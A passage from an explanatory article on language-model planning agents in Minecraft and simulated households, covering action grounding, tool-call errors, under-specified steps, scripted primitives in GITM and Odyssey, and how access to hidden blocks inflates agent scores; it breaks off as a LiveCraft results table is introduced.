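- **Ambiguity:** "open TV" should be "switch on TV".

To fix this, they listed all 47,522 legal combinations of action and object and computed an embedding for each. The language model writes several candidates for the next step, and the software computes their embeddings too. It then picks the legal action with the highest score, which combines the action's similarity to a candidate with the probability the model assigned to that candidate. The software adds this action to the prompt in place of the original wording, so the model continues from a step that the simulator accepts. If no legal action is close enough, the plan ends.

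Huang and colleagues tested language-model plans on 88 tasks. They counted a plan as executable if the simulator could parse it and every step met its preconditions. They also asked ten people whether each plan would achieve its task.

| Planner | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, free text | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3, nearest legal action | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex, free text | 18.1% | 64.9% |
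| Codex, nearest legal action | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| People using the simulator's own actions | 100% | 70.1% |

Executability rose a lot, but correctness fell by 10 to 12 points for both models. The standard errors were between 5 and 8 points, so either drop alone could be chance. Part of the loss came from compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which don't correspond to any single action. The rest came mostly from plans that ended too early, sometimes because the simulator lacked a necessary action. Even plans that people wrote using the legal actions scored below GPT-3's free text, so the set of actions probably limited how good a plan could be.

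A plan can also be executable without addressing the task. GPT-2, a small model, produced executable plans 39% of the time, more often than GPT-3 did in free text, mostly because it copied the example from its prompt regardless of the task.

A legal action can still be impossible at the moment. SayCan, the system that Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built for a kitchen robot, takes this into account. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". For an instruction i and a state s, the system scores every skill:

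score = p(skill is a useful next step | i) × p(skill succeeds | s)

The language model supplies the first probability by estimating how likely the skill's description is to be the next line of the plan. A value function, a network trained on the robot's successes and failures, supplies the second from the camera image. The robot carries out the highest-scoring skill, adds it to the plan and scores all the skills again until "done" scores highest.

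Suppose someone has spilled a drink, and the language model scores "pick up the sponge" at 0.5 and "find a sponge" at 0.3. No sponge is in view, so the value function gives picking one up a 0.1 chance of success and finding one a 0.9 chance. Multiplying the two numbers for each action gives 0.05 for picking up a sponge and 0.27 for finding one, so the robot looks for a sponge. The actual system's plan for a spill was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and stop.

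Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and completed 74%. Using the language model's score alone produced correct plans for 67%, and matching the model's free text to the nearest skill, as in Huang and colleagues' method, produced correct plans for 74%. The gap was widest on 11 instructions that depended on the situation, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned 64% of these correctly, compared with 36% for matching and 18% for the language model alone, though each instruction accounts for nine percentage points. Most failures on long tasks occurred because the language model chose "done" too soon.

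Embedding matching and SayCan both need a finite list of actions, and SayCan also needs a success estimate for each one. These requirements are easier to meet in a kitchen than in Minecraft, where an action that takes one of the game's 371 items and a quantity up to 64 has 23,744 possible forms, before counting tools or materials. Matching can handle a list that long because the software computes the list's embeddings only once, but scoring every entry with a language model at every step would be slow.

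### Errors in a finished step

More recent agents usually have the model fill in an action name and arguments directly. The examples below use GITM's planner prompt and action names.

| Error | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Output that doesn't parse | "First I'll dig down to level 53," with no JSON | The parser |
| Invented action | place(crafting_table) | A list of action names |
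| Wrong type | digdown("level fifty-three", stone_pickaxe) | A type check |
| Nonexistent item | mine(steel_ore, stone_pickaxe) | A list of the game's items |
| Right action, wrong arguments | mine(iron_ore, wooden_pickaxe) | The game's rules, or the result |

**Unparseable output** can stop the whole agent. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, covers 23 cases of unparseable output in LangChain, a library for building agents. In 18 of them, the parser's error crashed the program. Large models make format errors too. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), which tests models on unfamiliar tools, OpenAI's GPT-5 repeatedly used the wrong call format, while the other models almost never did.

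**Invented actions** occur even when the prompt lists every legal one. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model that had to choose its actions on web pages from a list. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list. Typically, the model had settled on a strategy, such as searching, and named a search button that the page didn't have. A model could make a similar mistake with the place action in the table, because human players put a crafting table on the ground before using it, while GITM's craft action uses it straight from the inventory.

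A simple defence is to check the name before running anything. If the name is unknown, the system in *ToolRLA* (2026) returns an error message listing the valid names, and its training data include examples of recovering from this error. Together with reinforcement learning, these measures cut invented calls from about 8% to under 1%.

**Wrong types** are easy to detect because the program only has to compare the value with the declared type. Constrained decoding can also prevent them by blocking every token (a word or piece of a word) that could not continue a valid call. The model then can't write prose, misspell an action's name or put text where a number belongs. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger et al., 2026) reports that constrained decoding reduced invented addresses and methods to zero in tests on calls to web services.

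**Nonexistent items** pass a type check because any name is a string. Lee and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter model what each of their goal items required, and then what those ingredients required in turn. Of the 75 items this produced, 8% don't exist in Minecraft. Another 23% depended on one of these, so an agent that followed the answers could not have made them. Names also change between versions. "Log" is valid in version 1.11.2, but in 1.19.2 an oak log is "oak_log".

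**Wrong arguments** can occur even when every name and type is valid. Lee and colleagues rebuilt an earlier agent, Optimus-1, with the same small model and found the wrong verb for an item in 37% of its failed attempts. One such error would be trying to craft an iron ingot from ore, which must be smelted. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a planner that copied ingredient counts from stored worst-case plans instead of reducing them to what the recipe needed. Such a step runs, but the agent gathers too much.

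Constrained decoding doesn't help here and can make matters worse. In *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote calls to a calendar program. Every call was valid with or without the constraint, but the constraint lowered the share of correct calls by 43.5 percentage points, to 48%. Every failure under the constraint included a wrong meeting duration. This was one small model on one task, so larger planners may not lose as much.

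In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such errors in the model's internal activity. They trained a simple classifier on the activity at the last token of each call, using models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In most tests, when given one wrong call and one correct call, the classifier rated the wrong one as more suspect over 80% of the time. It could flag a call before the agent acts on it, but it requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on models with public weights.

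Sometimes even running the action doesn't reveal the mistake. GITM's mine action counts as successful once the block has broken. Iron ore mined with a wooden pickaxe breaks but drops nothing, so the action would count as successful even though the agent got no ore. The only sign would be an unchanged inventory in the feedback.

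## Ambiguous and under-specified steps

Players' requests, and the plan steps that language models write in plain words, often leave open details that a structured action must specify. Three faults can cause this, and they need different remedies.

A step is ambiguous if it has several readings and the agent could act on any of them. "Take the pickaxe from the chest" is ambiguous when the chest holds a stone one and an iron one. A step is under-specified if it leaves out something the executing layer needs. "Mine some iron" has one sensible reading but gives no quantity. A step is impossible if no sequence of available actions would achieve it from the current state, however clear the wording. Choosing a reading fixes an ambiguous step and supplying the missing value fixes an under-specified one, but an impossible step needs a different goal or a different situation.

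Researchers don't always distinguish ambiguity from under-specification. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) call an instruction underspecified when it has several plausible interpretations. In their example, a user asks a shopping assistant to order the items on an emailed checklist, but the cart still holds three other items. The request is fairly clear about the checklist, but the assistant lacks a fact about the cart.

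Whether a step is complete, or even possible, also depends on the agent's situation. "Bake bread" needs no further detail if the agent is carrying wheat and a crafting table. If it has no wheat, the step has an unstated prerequisite, and if the agent also can't get any, the step is impossible.

### Five gaps in GITM's actions

Each action in GITM, the layered agent described earlier, has fixed arguments and a fixed point at which it ends, and a vague step lacks these.

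| Step | What is open | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Mine some iron" | The tool and the quantity | The game's rules for the tool, the larger goal for the quantity |
| "Go back" | The place | The agent's recent movements, or the player |
| "Bake bread", with no wheat | A prerequisite | The recipe and the inventory |
| "Look for a cave" | When to stop | A test for being at or in a cave |
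| "Build a shelter" | The whole design | A stored blueprint, the model's own design, or the player |

The game's rules determine which tool the step "mine some iron" requires, but not how much iron to mine. A pickaxe takes three ingots and a chestplate takes eight, so the planner has to set the quantity based on what the iron is for. If the quantity is too low, the agent must go back to the mine, and if it is too high, the agent wastes time it may need later.

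GITM gives "go back" a single meaning. When the agent digs down from the surface, the software stores its location. The return action walks the agent back to that point and then raises it by placing dirt under its feet. If the player meant "go back to the house", the agent ends up at the top of its shaft and the action still counts as successful. Only digging down stores a location, so an agent that walked into a cave could have none, or one from an earlier trip. The planner couldn't specify the house as a destination anyway, because none of its actions accepts a general location.

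"Bake bread" is incomplete and misleading, because Minecraft players make bread from three wheat at a crafting table, not in a furnace. The recipe gives the correct verb and the ingredient, and the inventory shows that the wheat is missing. GITM's planner prompt instructs the model to plan how to get any object it needs but doesn't have. The agent obtained bread in 95% of attempts.

To carry out "look for a cave", the `explore` action needs something to detect, and it fails if it finds nothing within 10,000 steps, a little over eight minutes. GITM's simulated lidar reports blocks and creatures, but a cave is an empty space, so the search would probably run to the limit. That would use five sixths of the 12,000 steps that Zhu and colleagues allowed for the whole diamond task. Even with a working detector, someone would have to decide whether seeing the entrance is enough to complete the step.

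The MineRL BASALT competition, which began in 2021, deliberately set under-specified tasks. In one, the agent had to find a cave and end the attempt once inside. Others were to make a waterfall, build an animal pen, and build a house that matched the style of a village. The organisers had no program that could recognise success, so people compared recordings of the attempts. This works for ranking agents afterwards, but an agent can't use it mid-search to decide whether to stop.

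"Build a shelter" leaves the most details undecided, but the blueprint for GITM's `build` action must give the type and position of every block. A plain hut five blocks square, with walls three blocks high, a doorway and a flat roof, takes 71 blocks. The action succeeds once every block is in place, whether or not the hut keeps zombies out. The player might also have been happy with a hole in a hillside, which takes seconds to dig.

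### What unmentioned facts cost

*GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how well agents cope when an instruction omits a fact they could find in their surroundings. The tests use a text simulator of laboratories, offices and other rooms, where agents give commands such as going to an object or grabbing it. An agent can clean a table only while holding a cleaning tool. Some objects are too heavy for one agent, so a single model controls two agents that can lift them together.

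Their headline result is that agents succeed on 85 to 96% of tasks when the instruction fully specifies the action, and on 29 to 53% when success depends on something it doesn't mention. The lower range matches only the hardest of their seven categories, in which two agents must cooperate and also find a tool. Those tasks need more coordination as well as more inference, so the missing fact can't account for the whole drop. The simpler categories separate the effects better. These are the ranges for the ten models that the paper treats as frontier models:

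| Task | What the agent must work out | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Put a named object in a named place | Nothing further | 85.2–96.6% |
| Clean a table | Which tool it needs | 73.4–89.9% |
| Move a heavy object | That one agent can't lift it | 77.5–92.5% |
| Move the heaviest box | Which box that is | 41.9–77.8% |
| Repair a television together | The tool and the joint actions | 32.0–53.0% |

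Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only from 95.3% to 89.9% when it had to work out which tool to use. Comparing properties was harder for most models. In one run, a small model had to pick the heaviest black item but took a silver one, although its input gave the colour and weight of all three candidates.

These figures are weak evidence about steps such as "go back" or "look for a cave", because the benchmark's reviewers removed instructions like these. They rejected an instruction to clean everything in a room because it didn't specify when to stop, and one to move "the large box" because several boxes might count as large. Instructions that were ambiguous or lacked detail made up 37% of rejections. GroundAct therefore tests how models handle unstated prerequisites when the goal is clear.

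Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples from successful runs in their simulator, which helped with some of these gaps more than others. The model's success rate rose from 0.6% to 76.3% on fully specified commands and from 1.8% to 45.0% on tasks that needed a tool, but only from 1.5% to 5.5% on tasks with objects too heavy for one agent. The model seems to have learned what the commands look like, but not when an object's unstated weight requires a different command.

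### Defaults, recipes and the inventory

A default is the simplest way to fill a gap because it needs no further information. GITM's prompts contain the basic-tool rule described earlier and a similar one for plans. When several plans would work, the model must choose the easiest for the current state, under the instruction "Do not provide options, always make the final decision." This makes the plan executable, since a program can't execute "kill a sheep or a cow". It also hides the ambiguity, because the agent acts on one reading without telling the player there was another.

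A wrong default matters more when the agent can't easily reverse it. If the agent kills a cow instead of a sheep and the player also wanted wool, it only has to walk a short way to find a sheep. If it spends its only three ingots on a pickaxe when the player wanted a bucket, it has to go back underground for more iron. The basic-tool rule mostly slows the agent down, since a stone pickaxe is slower than an iron one. This slowdown barely shows in GITM's results because Zhu and colleagues made blocks break much faster than in the ordinary game.

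Retrieval works well for filling in details that are the same in every world, such as a recipe or the depth of an ore. In GITM's tests on the diamond task, with 40 games per version, giving the planner recipes and wiki text raised the share of runs that made an iron pickaxe from 20% to 57.5%, and the share that reached a diamond from 5% to 35%. A wrong entry would mislead the planner every time it was retrieved. Retrieval also tends to fill only the fields in the goal format, so a plan can omit smelting fuel if the format has no field for it.

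The inventory shows whether the agent already has items it needs, such as a pickaxe or enough planks, but not what is behind the next hill or what the player wants. GITM includes the inventory in every query to the language model, along with the depth and surrounding biome, so checking it takes no game time.

### Remembered plans and flawed instructions

GITM also fills gaps in its plans by reusing actions that worked before. It stores the actions each time the agent achieves a sub-goal, and after five successes a language model merges them into one reference plan. The model is prompted to leave out steps that dealt only with accidents and to restore necessary steps that the agent had skipped through luck. The next time the sub-goal comes up, the planner receives this plan, which includes values that have already worked, such as the exploration strategy. Adding this memory raised the share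 of runs that made an iron pickaxe from 57.5% to 95%, and the share that obtained a diamond from 35% to 67.5%.

A remembered plan can be wrong for the current world, though. In *Beyond Blind Following*, Fu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do with instructions that don't fit. Every task had a clear goal and a solution, and only the instructions or their fit with the world varied. In one setting, a dungeon game, the agent had to collect materials, craft a weapon and defeat a boss. The middle column shows results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, on 100 tasks per condition.

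| Instructions | GPT-4.1 mini | People |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and detailed | 70% | 61% |
| Vague outline of a strategy | 52% | 83% |
| Some information missing | 48% | 67% |
| Correct once, but the game has changed | 42% | 78% |
| False recipe | 12% | 44% |
| None | 16% | 33% |

Only five people were tested, so their surprisingly good results with flawed instructions may be chance. The model did much better with a vague outline than with no instructions, but a false recipe didn't help. If this carries over to plan steps, a planner loses less by leaving a field open than by filling it with a wrong value, provided something can fill it later. The size of the effect varies with the task. In a cooking game, the same model succeeded in 98% of attempts with correct instructions and at least 91% with each kind of flawed instructions.

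An agent can notice a problem and still not fix it. In one cooking task, the instructions were to harvest corn at the farm, but the corn wasn't ripe. The agent found raw corn in the store but decided not to buy it because the instructions specified the farm.

Warning the model gave mixed results. Fu and colleagues added a note that the instructions might be flawed, along with an example of recovering from a flaw. Success rose from 48% to 60% in kitchens where stored ingredients had gone missing, but fell from 22% to 16% on routes with wrong distances. In the cooking game with correct instructions, it fell from 65% to 58% because the agent began treating them as suspect.

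### Looking before acting

A recipe doesn't specify whether a cow is nearby or the house has a crafting table, because these facts differ between worlds and change over time. The agent has to look, and it can fail by not looking or by ignoring what it finds.

To estimate how common these two failures are, Jiang and colleagues examined 60 failed runs by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Half came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and half from AppWorld, in which an agent works across nine simulated apps such as email and online shopping.

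| Main cause of failure | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never gathered the information | 8 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| The agent had the information and overlooked it | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Something else | 2 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

In a typical case of missing information, the user asked the agent to delete a payment card from all apps, and it deleted the card from one without checking the others. The samples are small, and the difference between the two columns could come partly from the labelling method, because a text-matching script sorted the household failures and a language model sorted the app failures. In both columns, gathering more information would have fixed only some of the failures.

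In a GroundAct experiment, Wang and colleagues gave models a complete description of their surroundings. A 72-billion-parameter model's success rate on tasks that needed a tool rose from 56.4% to 84.0%, because it no longer had to search for the tool. Its success rate on tasks with objects too heavy for one agent fell from 65.4% to 42.5%. The description included the objects' weights, but also a great deal of irrelevant detail.

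ACCORD, a method from Jiang and colleagues, uses a second agent to check each action that would change the environment before the main agent takes it. The second agent searches earlier observations for relevant facts and makes read-only queries for any that are missing. It then approves the action or blocks it and sends back the conflicting evidence. The same check applies when the main agent wants to declare the task finished, which helps with steps that have no clear end.

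On the harder AppWorld tasks, ACCORD raised GPT-5-mini's success from 42.0% to 62.6% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model, from 73.4% to 84.2%. In ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini solved 85 of 109 tasks, up from 77. Results on the easier AppWorld tasks show that the timing matters:

| Version, with GPT-5-mini | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.7% |
| Told to survey the apps before starting | 61.9% |
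| Told to inspect contents and not guess them | 69.6% |
| Both instructions | 72.0% |
| Both instructions and the second agent | 78.0% |

An early survey alone didn't help, probably because it wasn't yet clear which facts the agent would need. Prompting the model to criticise and refine its own actions without gathering new evidence lowered success to 60.1%.

Checking the state of the world can take longer in Minecraft than in AppWorld, where a query changes nothing and nothing else happens while the agent makes it. A Minecraft agent can read its inventory through a programming interface just as easily, but to find out what lies behind a hill, it has to walk there while night approaches. It would probably do best to save checks that require exploring for actions that are hard to undo, such as using up scarce ingots or leaving a safe place at dusk.

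### Asking the player

Some gaps concern only what the player wants, such as which house to return to or what the shelter should look like, and the agent can't fill them by looking around. The IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) competitions of 2021 and 2022 addressed this problem. One participant, the architect, described a structure in words, and another, the builder, assembled it from blocks in a Minecraft-like world. The 2022 competition included deciding whether an instruction was clear enough to follow and, if not, which question to ask. MineNPC-Task, the companion benchmark described earlier, stores such questions with the steps of its plans.

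A question interrupts the player, and the game advances 1,200 steps for every minute the agent waits for an answer. The agent should weigh that delay against how likely a guess is to be wrong and how serious the mistake would be. Suppose the agent would choose the wrong kind of shelter one time in four, and rebuilding takes eight minutes. Guessing then wastes two minutes on average, so a ten-second question is better. If the agent is choosing between two nearby oaks, even a ten-second question would waste more time than a wrong guess.

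The player's answer also needs the right kind of detail. *Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) paired each of 142,987 movement recordings, from robots, cars and games including Minecraft, with three written instructions. The concise version lists the main moves in about 14 to 23 words. The intricate version also describes the surroundings, in 57 to 73 words. The landmark version ties each move to something visible, such as turning left at the corner of a stone tower. Agents then had to predict the whole sequence of movements from the instruction and the first image.

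Landmark instructions worked best, and the intricate ones, though longest, did worse than the concise ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent benefits more from clear links between movements and visible targets than from extra description. The scores measure how closely a predicted path matches the recorded one, so an agent that reached the right place by another route would lose points. But the result suggests that "go back to the stone tower" would help an agent more than a long description of the way there.

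### Declining an impossible step

If a step is impossible, no guess will work, so the agent should stop early and report it. In *Plancraft*, Dagan, Keller and Lascarides (2024) tested whether language models can recognise such cases. Their environment reproduces only Minecraft's crafting screen. The agent receives a target item and an inventory that includes irrelevant items, and it makes the target by moving and smelting items. In 17% of the tasks, they made the target impossible to craft by removing materials that the recipe depends on. The agent can end an attempt with an action called `impossible`.

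The F1 score for giving up on impossible tasks combines how often the agent was right when it gave up with how many of the impossible tasks it caught, and a perfect score is 1. In the test set, 20 of 117 tasks were impossible, so an agent that gave up on everything would score about 0.29. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters got the best result, 0.71, when it could look up recipes. Without recipes, it scored 0.45. To know that an item can't be made, the model has to rule out every recipe for it, which it can't do if it is unsure of the recipes.

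The option to give up also lowered success on solvable tasks, from 22% to 12% for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and from 67% to 65% for the larger Llama. The smaller model used `impossible` 0.85 times per task on average and scored 0.32, barely better than always giving up. Giving up early did reduce its token use from about 63,000 to 15,400 per task. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are out of date, but a newer model would also need recipe knowledge.

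Dagan and colleagues made the question easier than it is in the full game, because their agent sees its whole inventory and can't leave to find more materials. In the open world, a missing material usually exists somewhere. Suppose a player asks an agent in a desert for a jungle boat, which GITM's agent rarely managed to make. The agent can't tell from its inventory whether the nearest jungle is two minutes away or an hour. It may decline a task it could have finished, or spend the rest of the game looking for a jungle.

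## Game-level primitives and what they take for granted

A primitive is a routine that carries out an action the planner can name without explaining how to do it. Which actions are primitives therefore depends on the interface. An agent that plays by keyboard has to work out which keys will take it to a tree. In GITM, the layered agent by Zhu and colleagues, walking to a tree is a single action, and some agents can get a diamond with one call. The programmer who wrote the routine also decided what counts as success.

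### How GITM's scripts work

Zhu and colleagues wrote GITM's primitives by hand instead of using learned controllers, because they argue that the limits of such controllers are hard to establish. Getting an item relies mostly on five of these scripts.

The `explore` script divides the world into a grid of squares 20 blocks wide, and the agent moves from the centre of one square to another until it detects the object. On the surface the search is breadth-first, so the agent visits nearby squares before distant ones. Underground it is depth-first, so the agent keeps going one way before it turns back, digging a tunnel one block wide and two high as it goes. Depth-first search suits mining because walking back through a finished tunnel reveals nothing new.

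The script times out after 10,000 steps. At Minecraft's normal walking speed of about 4.3 metres a second, the agent can walk a little over two kilometres in that time, enough to cover about 100 squares, or an area roughly 200 metres across.

The `approach` script picks the nearest visible object of the right kind and plans a route with A*, a standard search method. A* repeatedly extends the route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. The agent can move in four directions, jump, drop down, and climb by placing a block under its feet. The script's map covers only the area within 10 blocks of the agent, so it plans the route to a more distant target one stretch at a time. The script succeeds when the agent is less than two blocks from the target along every axis.

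The `mine` script hits a block until it breaks, then walks over to collect what dropped. The `digdown` script repeatedly breaks the block under the agent's feet until the agent reaches the requested level, then changes the agent's recorded status to "underground".

The `craft` script calls the simulator's crafting function and succeeds when the agent has the item. It fails if materials are missing, if the agent can't place the crafting table or furnace, or if the function returns an error.

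### Where the iron ore list can stop

The earlier plan for one iron ore had four actions: `digdown` to level 53, `explore` for iron ore, `approach` it, and `mine` it with a stone pickaxe. Each action can fail openly, which stops execution of the list, or succeed but leave the agent in trouble.

| Action | It fails if | It can succeed even though |
|---|---|---|
| digdown | The pickaxe is missing, or 10,000 steps pass | The agent has dropped into a cave full of monsters |
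| explore | No iron ore comes into view within 10,000 steps | The visible ore is on the far side of a ravine |
| approach | No ore is in view, or the script finds no path | A zombie has followed the agent |
| mine | The ore is out of view or out of reach, or the pickaxe is missing | The ore fell into lava before the agent could pick it up |

A lost piece of ore, like ore mined with the wrong pickaxe, would show up only as an unchanged inventory in the feedback.

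The `explore` call also takes a search strategy as an argument, which the example sets to "tunnel". This value seems to have no effect, because the script chooses between its two searches based on the agent's recorded status. That status changes when the agent digs down, so an agent that walked into a cave would probably search it as if it were open ground.

### What GITM's scripts rely on

The scripts are short partly because Zhu and colleagues made the game easier to act in. They instruct the planner in its prompt not to place a crafting table or walk up to one, since `craft` works only with a table in the inventory. Unlike a human player, GITM's agent can't use a table placed next to it.

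Zhu and colleagues also set the breaking speed to 100, which helps most underground. A stone pickaxe normally takes about 12 steps to break a block of stone, so each metre of a tunnel two blocks high takes about 24 steps of digging and 5 of walking. If each block breaks in one step, a metre takes about 7 steps, and a search of 10,000 steps reaches roughly four times as far. They set the agent's strength to 100 as well, which presumably shortens fights.

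The agent finds objects with simulated lidar and doesn't use the game's images. Its rays are 5 degrees apart, so beyond about 11 metres the gap between them is wider than a block, and the agent can miss a single block of ore. Lidar also can't identify the type of an item lying on the ground. But it works in the dark and never mistakes one block for another, whereas a system that reads images has to learn to tell blocks apart.

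Zhu and colleagues tested a version of GITM without the scripts, in which the language model had to produce keyboard and mouse operations directly, and it never made a crafting table. This is weak evidence about how well language models can use a keyboard and mouse, because the model received no observations of its surroundings.

### Which items GITM failed to get

Zhu and colleagues tested the agent on 262 items with no limit on time or language-model queries, so these success rates are not comparable with those from tests that stop after ten minutes. They played 20 games per item, increasing to 50, 100 and finally 200 if the agent had succeeded at most once.

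The agent made wooden tools in every game. It got melons in 10% of games and pumpkins in 15%, and made rabbit stew in 0.5%.

Rare biomes explain some of the low rates, as with the jungle boat. All five items made from jungle wood have a rate of 10%, and so do melons, which grow in jungles. The three red sandstone items all have a rate of 6%. A single `explore` call covers an area only about 200 metres across, and the nearest jungle can be much farther away.

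Quantity matters too. The diamond items show this well, because they all require an iron pickaxe and little else that is hard to get.

| Item | Diamonds needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shovel | 1 | 70% |
| Sword, hoe | 2 | 65% |
| Pickaxe, axe | 3 | 50% |
| Boots | 4 | 40% |
| Helmet | 5 | 40% |
| Leggings | 7 | 35% |
| Chestplate | 8 | 25% |
| Block of diamond | 9 | 15% |

The plan for a diamond chestplate is hardly more complicated than the plan for a diamond shovel, but the agent has to find more diamonds, and it can die or get stuck during each search.

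Rabbit stew requires five ingredients, listed here with the agent's success rate for each: cooked rabbit (25%), a carrot (15%), a baked potato (15%), a mushroom (85% for the brown kind) and a bowl (100%). If these successes were independent, the agent would get all five in 0.25 × 0.15 × 0.15 × 0.85 × 1 = 0.48% of games. It made the stew in one game of 200. One success is too few to confirm the calculation, but the scarcity of the ingredients could explain the low rate even if the stew is not especially hard to plan.

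The carrots and potatoes are scarce partly because Zhu and colleagues set up the worlds without villages. Players usually find both in village farms, so this leaves rare drops from zombies.

The agent got apples in only 4% of games, and neither distance nor a long recipe explains this. Oak trees are common, but only about one oak leaf block in 200 drops an apple. GITM has no script for breaking leaves until an apple falls, so the planner has to keep issuing commands to break more. This missing skill may be the cause of the low rate.

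Time was probably not the main obstacle, since the agent got a diamond in 67.5% of games with a ten-minute limit and in 70% without one. Zhu and colleagues don't break down the failures by cause, so it's unclear how many were deaths.

### Odyssey and planning inside the primitive

A single action can do much more in *ODYSSEY* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) than in GITM. The agent, Odyssey, has a library of 40 "primitive" and 183 "compositional" skills, all written as programs on top of the Mineflayer library. Of the primitive skills, 32 are operations such as mining a given block, planting seeds or cooking food, and 8 deal with positions, such as checking what is directly above a block. The compositional skills combine these into complete jobs such as mineDiamond, craftIronPickaxe and shearSheep. Since the planner can request either kind by name, both are primitives in the sense used here.

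The language model states a sub-goal in words rather than writing code. The software then retrieves the skills whose descriptions have embeddings closest to that of the sub-goal, and the model picks one.

The compositional skills check their own prerequisites. If the agent calls mineDiamond without an iron pickaxe, the program calls craftIronPickaxe, which obtains whatever is missing. Getting a diamond from nothing involves 13 nested skills. The program works through much the same tree that GITM's language model builds, but the tree is fixed in code, so the model can't leave out a step.

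Liu and colleagues ran the library 120 times on each of five tasks. It obtained a diamond within five minutes in 21.7% of runs, within ten minutes in 92.5%, and within fifteen in all of them. But they set the game to its peaceful difficulty, which has no hostile monsters, and let the agent keep its items when it died. The result is good evidence that the programs work but almost no evidence about the planner, because no planning remains once the model has picked mineDiamond.

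Liu and colleagues switched off the automatic prerequisites in a set of farming tasks, so the model had to plan those steps itself. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained on questions and answers about Minecraft.

| Task | Preparation the model must plan | 8-billion-parameter model | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect seeds | None | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hoe farmland | Make a hoe | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
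| Shear a sheep | Make shears | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Milk a cow | Make a bucket | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cook meat | Kill an animal | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

With only five attempts each, the individual figures are rough. Collecting water requires a bucket, as milking a cow does, and the smaller model managed it in four of five attempts, so planning prerequisites can't be its only problem. But milking a cow takes far less preparation than finding a diamond, and the smaller model mostly failed at it when it had to handle the prerequisites itself.

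### EviCraft and blocks the agent has never seen

Odyssey is probably also fast because Mineflayer's search function checks every block the game has sent to the agent's computer, including blocks deep inside rock. A search for diamond ore can therefore return the location of ore that no player could have seen. Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their own agents' searches include hidden blocks.

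*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the published code of Odyssey and four other agents, and finds that the tools in all five choose targets without checking whether they are visible. Three of these agents limit the language model's input to things the agent could perceive, but their tools still use the hidden information.

GITM's scripts are stricter. The `explore` action succeeds only when a ray hits the object, so the agent has to see ore before it can go to it. But the route planner uses a grid of nearby blocks that the simulator copies from the world, including hidden ones, so the agent can route around a pit it has not yet seen.

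Yi and colleagues built a version of Minecraft in which they can switch an agent's access to hidden information on and off to measure how much it helps. In the restricted setting, the software keeps a record of the blocks the agent has evidence for. It casts rays up to 64 blocks in every direction from the agent's eyes and records the first solid surface each ray hits. It also records blocks the agent touches or breaks, and removes any block the agent hasn't observed for 20 seconds. Every tool, including the route planner, can use only this record. In the open setting, the tools can use every block in the surrounding area, at any depth, as Mineflayer's tools can.

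In one check, they sealed a diamond ore behind a wall and ran the same script in both settings. The agent mined the ore in the open setting, but in the restricted setting the search returned nothing and the agent mined nothing.

They then gave six language models an hour of game time to get as far as possible, with 50 runs per model in each setting. The game paused while a model generated its response. They also ran separate stages of the game, supplying the necessary equipment.

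| Test | Restricted | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Three mid-sized models reach a diamond | 32–40% | 76–94% |
| The strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reaches obsidian | 12% | 82% |
| Stages with nothing hidden to find (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 148 of 150 | 149 of 150 |
| Stages with something hidden to find (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 41 of 150 | 125 of 150 |

The planners and tools were the same in both columns, so the gap comes from the difference in information. With twice the time, the share of DeepSeek's restricted runs that reached a diamond rose only from 32% to 46%. The choice of setting also mattered more than the choice of model, since each mid-sized model scored higher in the open setting than Kimi K3.1 Pro did in the restricted one.

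To find where the hidden information mattered, Yi and colleagues also tested a version in which only the tools could use hidden blocks. Everything the model received or asked for directly stayed restricted. This recovered 70% of the score gap for DeepSeek and 98% for GLM 5.3 Flash, another mid-sized model. Part of the effect came from a tool that digs a tunnel until it finds a given block. In 737 of DeepSeek's 851 calls to it, the tool returned the target's coordinates before the agent had broken any blocks. Restricting this tool's search for targets too reduced the share of the gap that DeepSeek recovered from 70% to 48%.

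Even in the restricted setting, the agent sees in all directions at once, can see in the dark, and always identifies blocks correctly. When Yi and colleagues narrowed its view to a 110-degree cone, the share of DeepSeek's runs that reached a diamond fell from 32% to 10%. All of these runs used one agent design, and a different design might search better.

### Whether a rich interface does the planner's work

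One objection to agents like Odyssey is that the interface solves the task and the planner only names it. A measurement of how much the interface contributes comes from Xie, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCraft*, who ran the same models on the same tasks with different controls while the game kept running. The "basic" tools allow local actions such as walking, mining one block or crafting one recipe. The "macro" tools add the positions of hidden blocks, route planning, recursive crafting and a routine for fighting the dragon. These are the results for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they tested, with scores out of 100:

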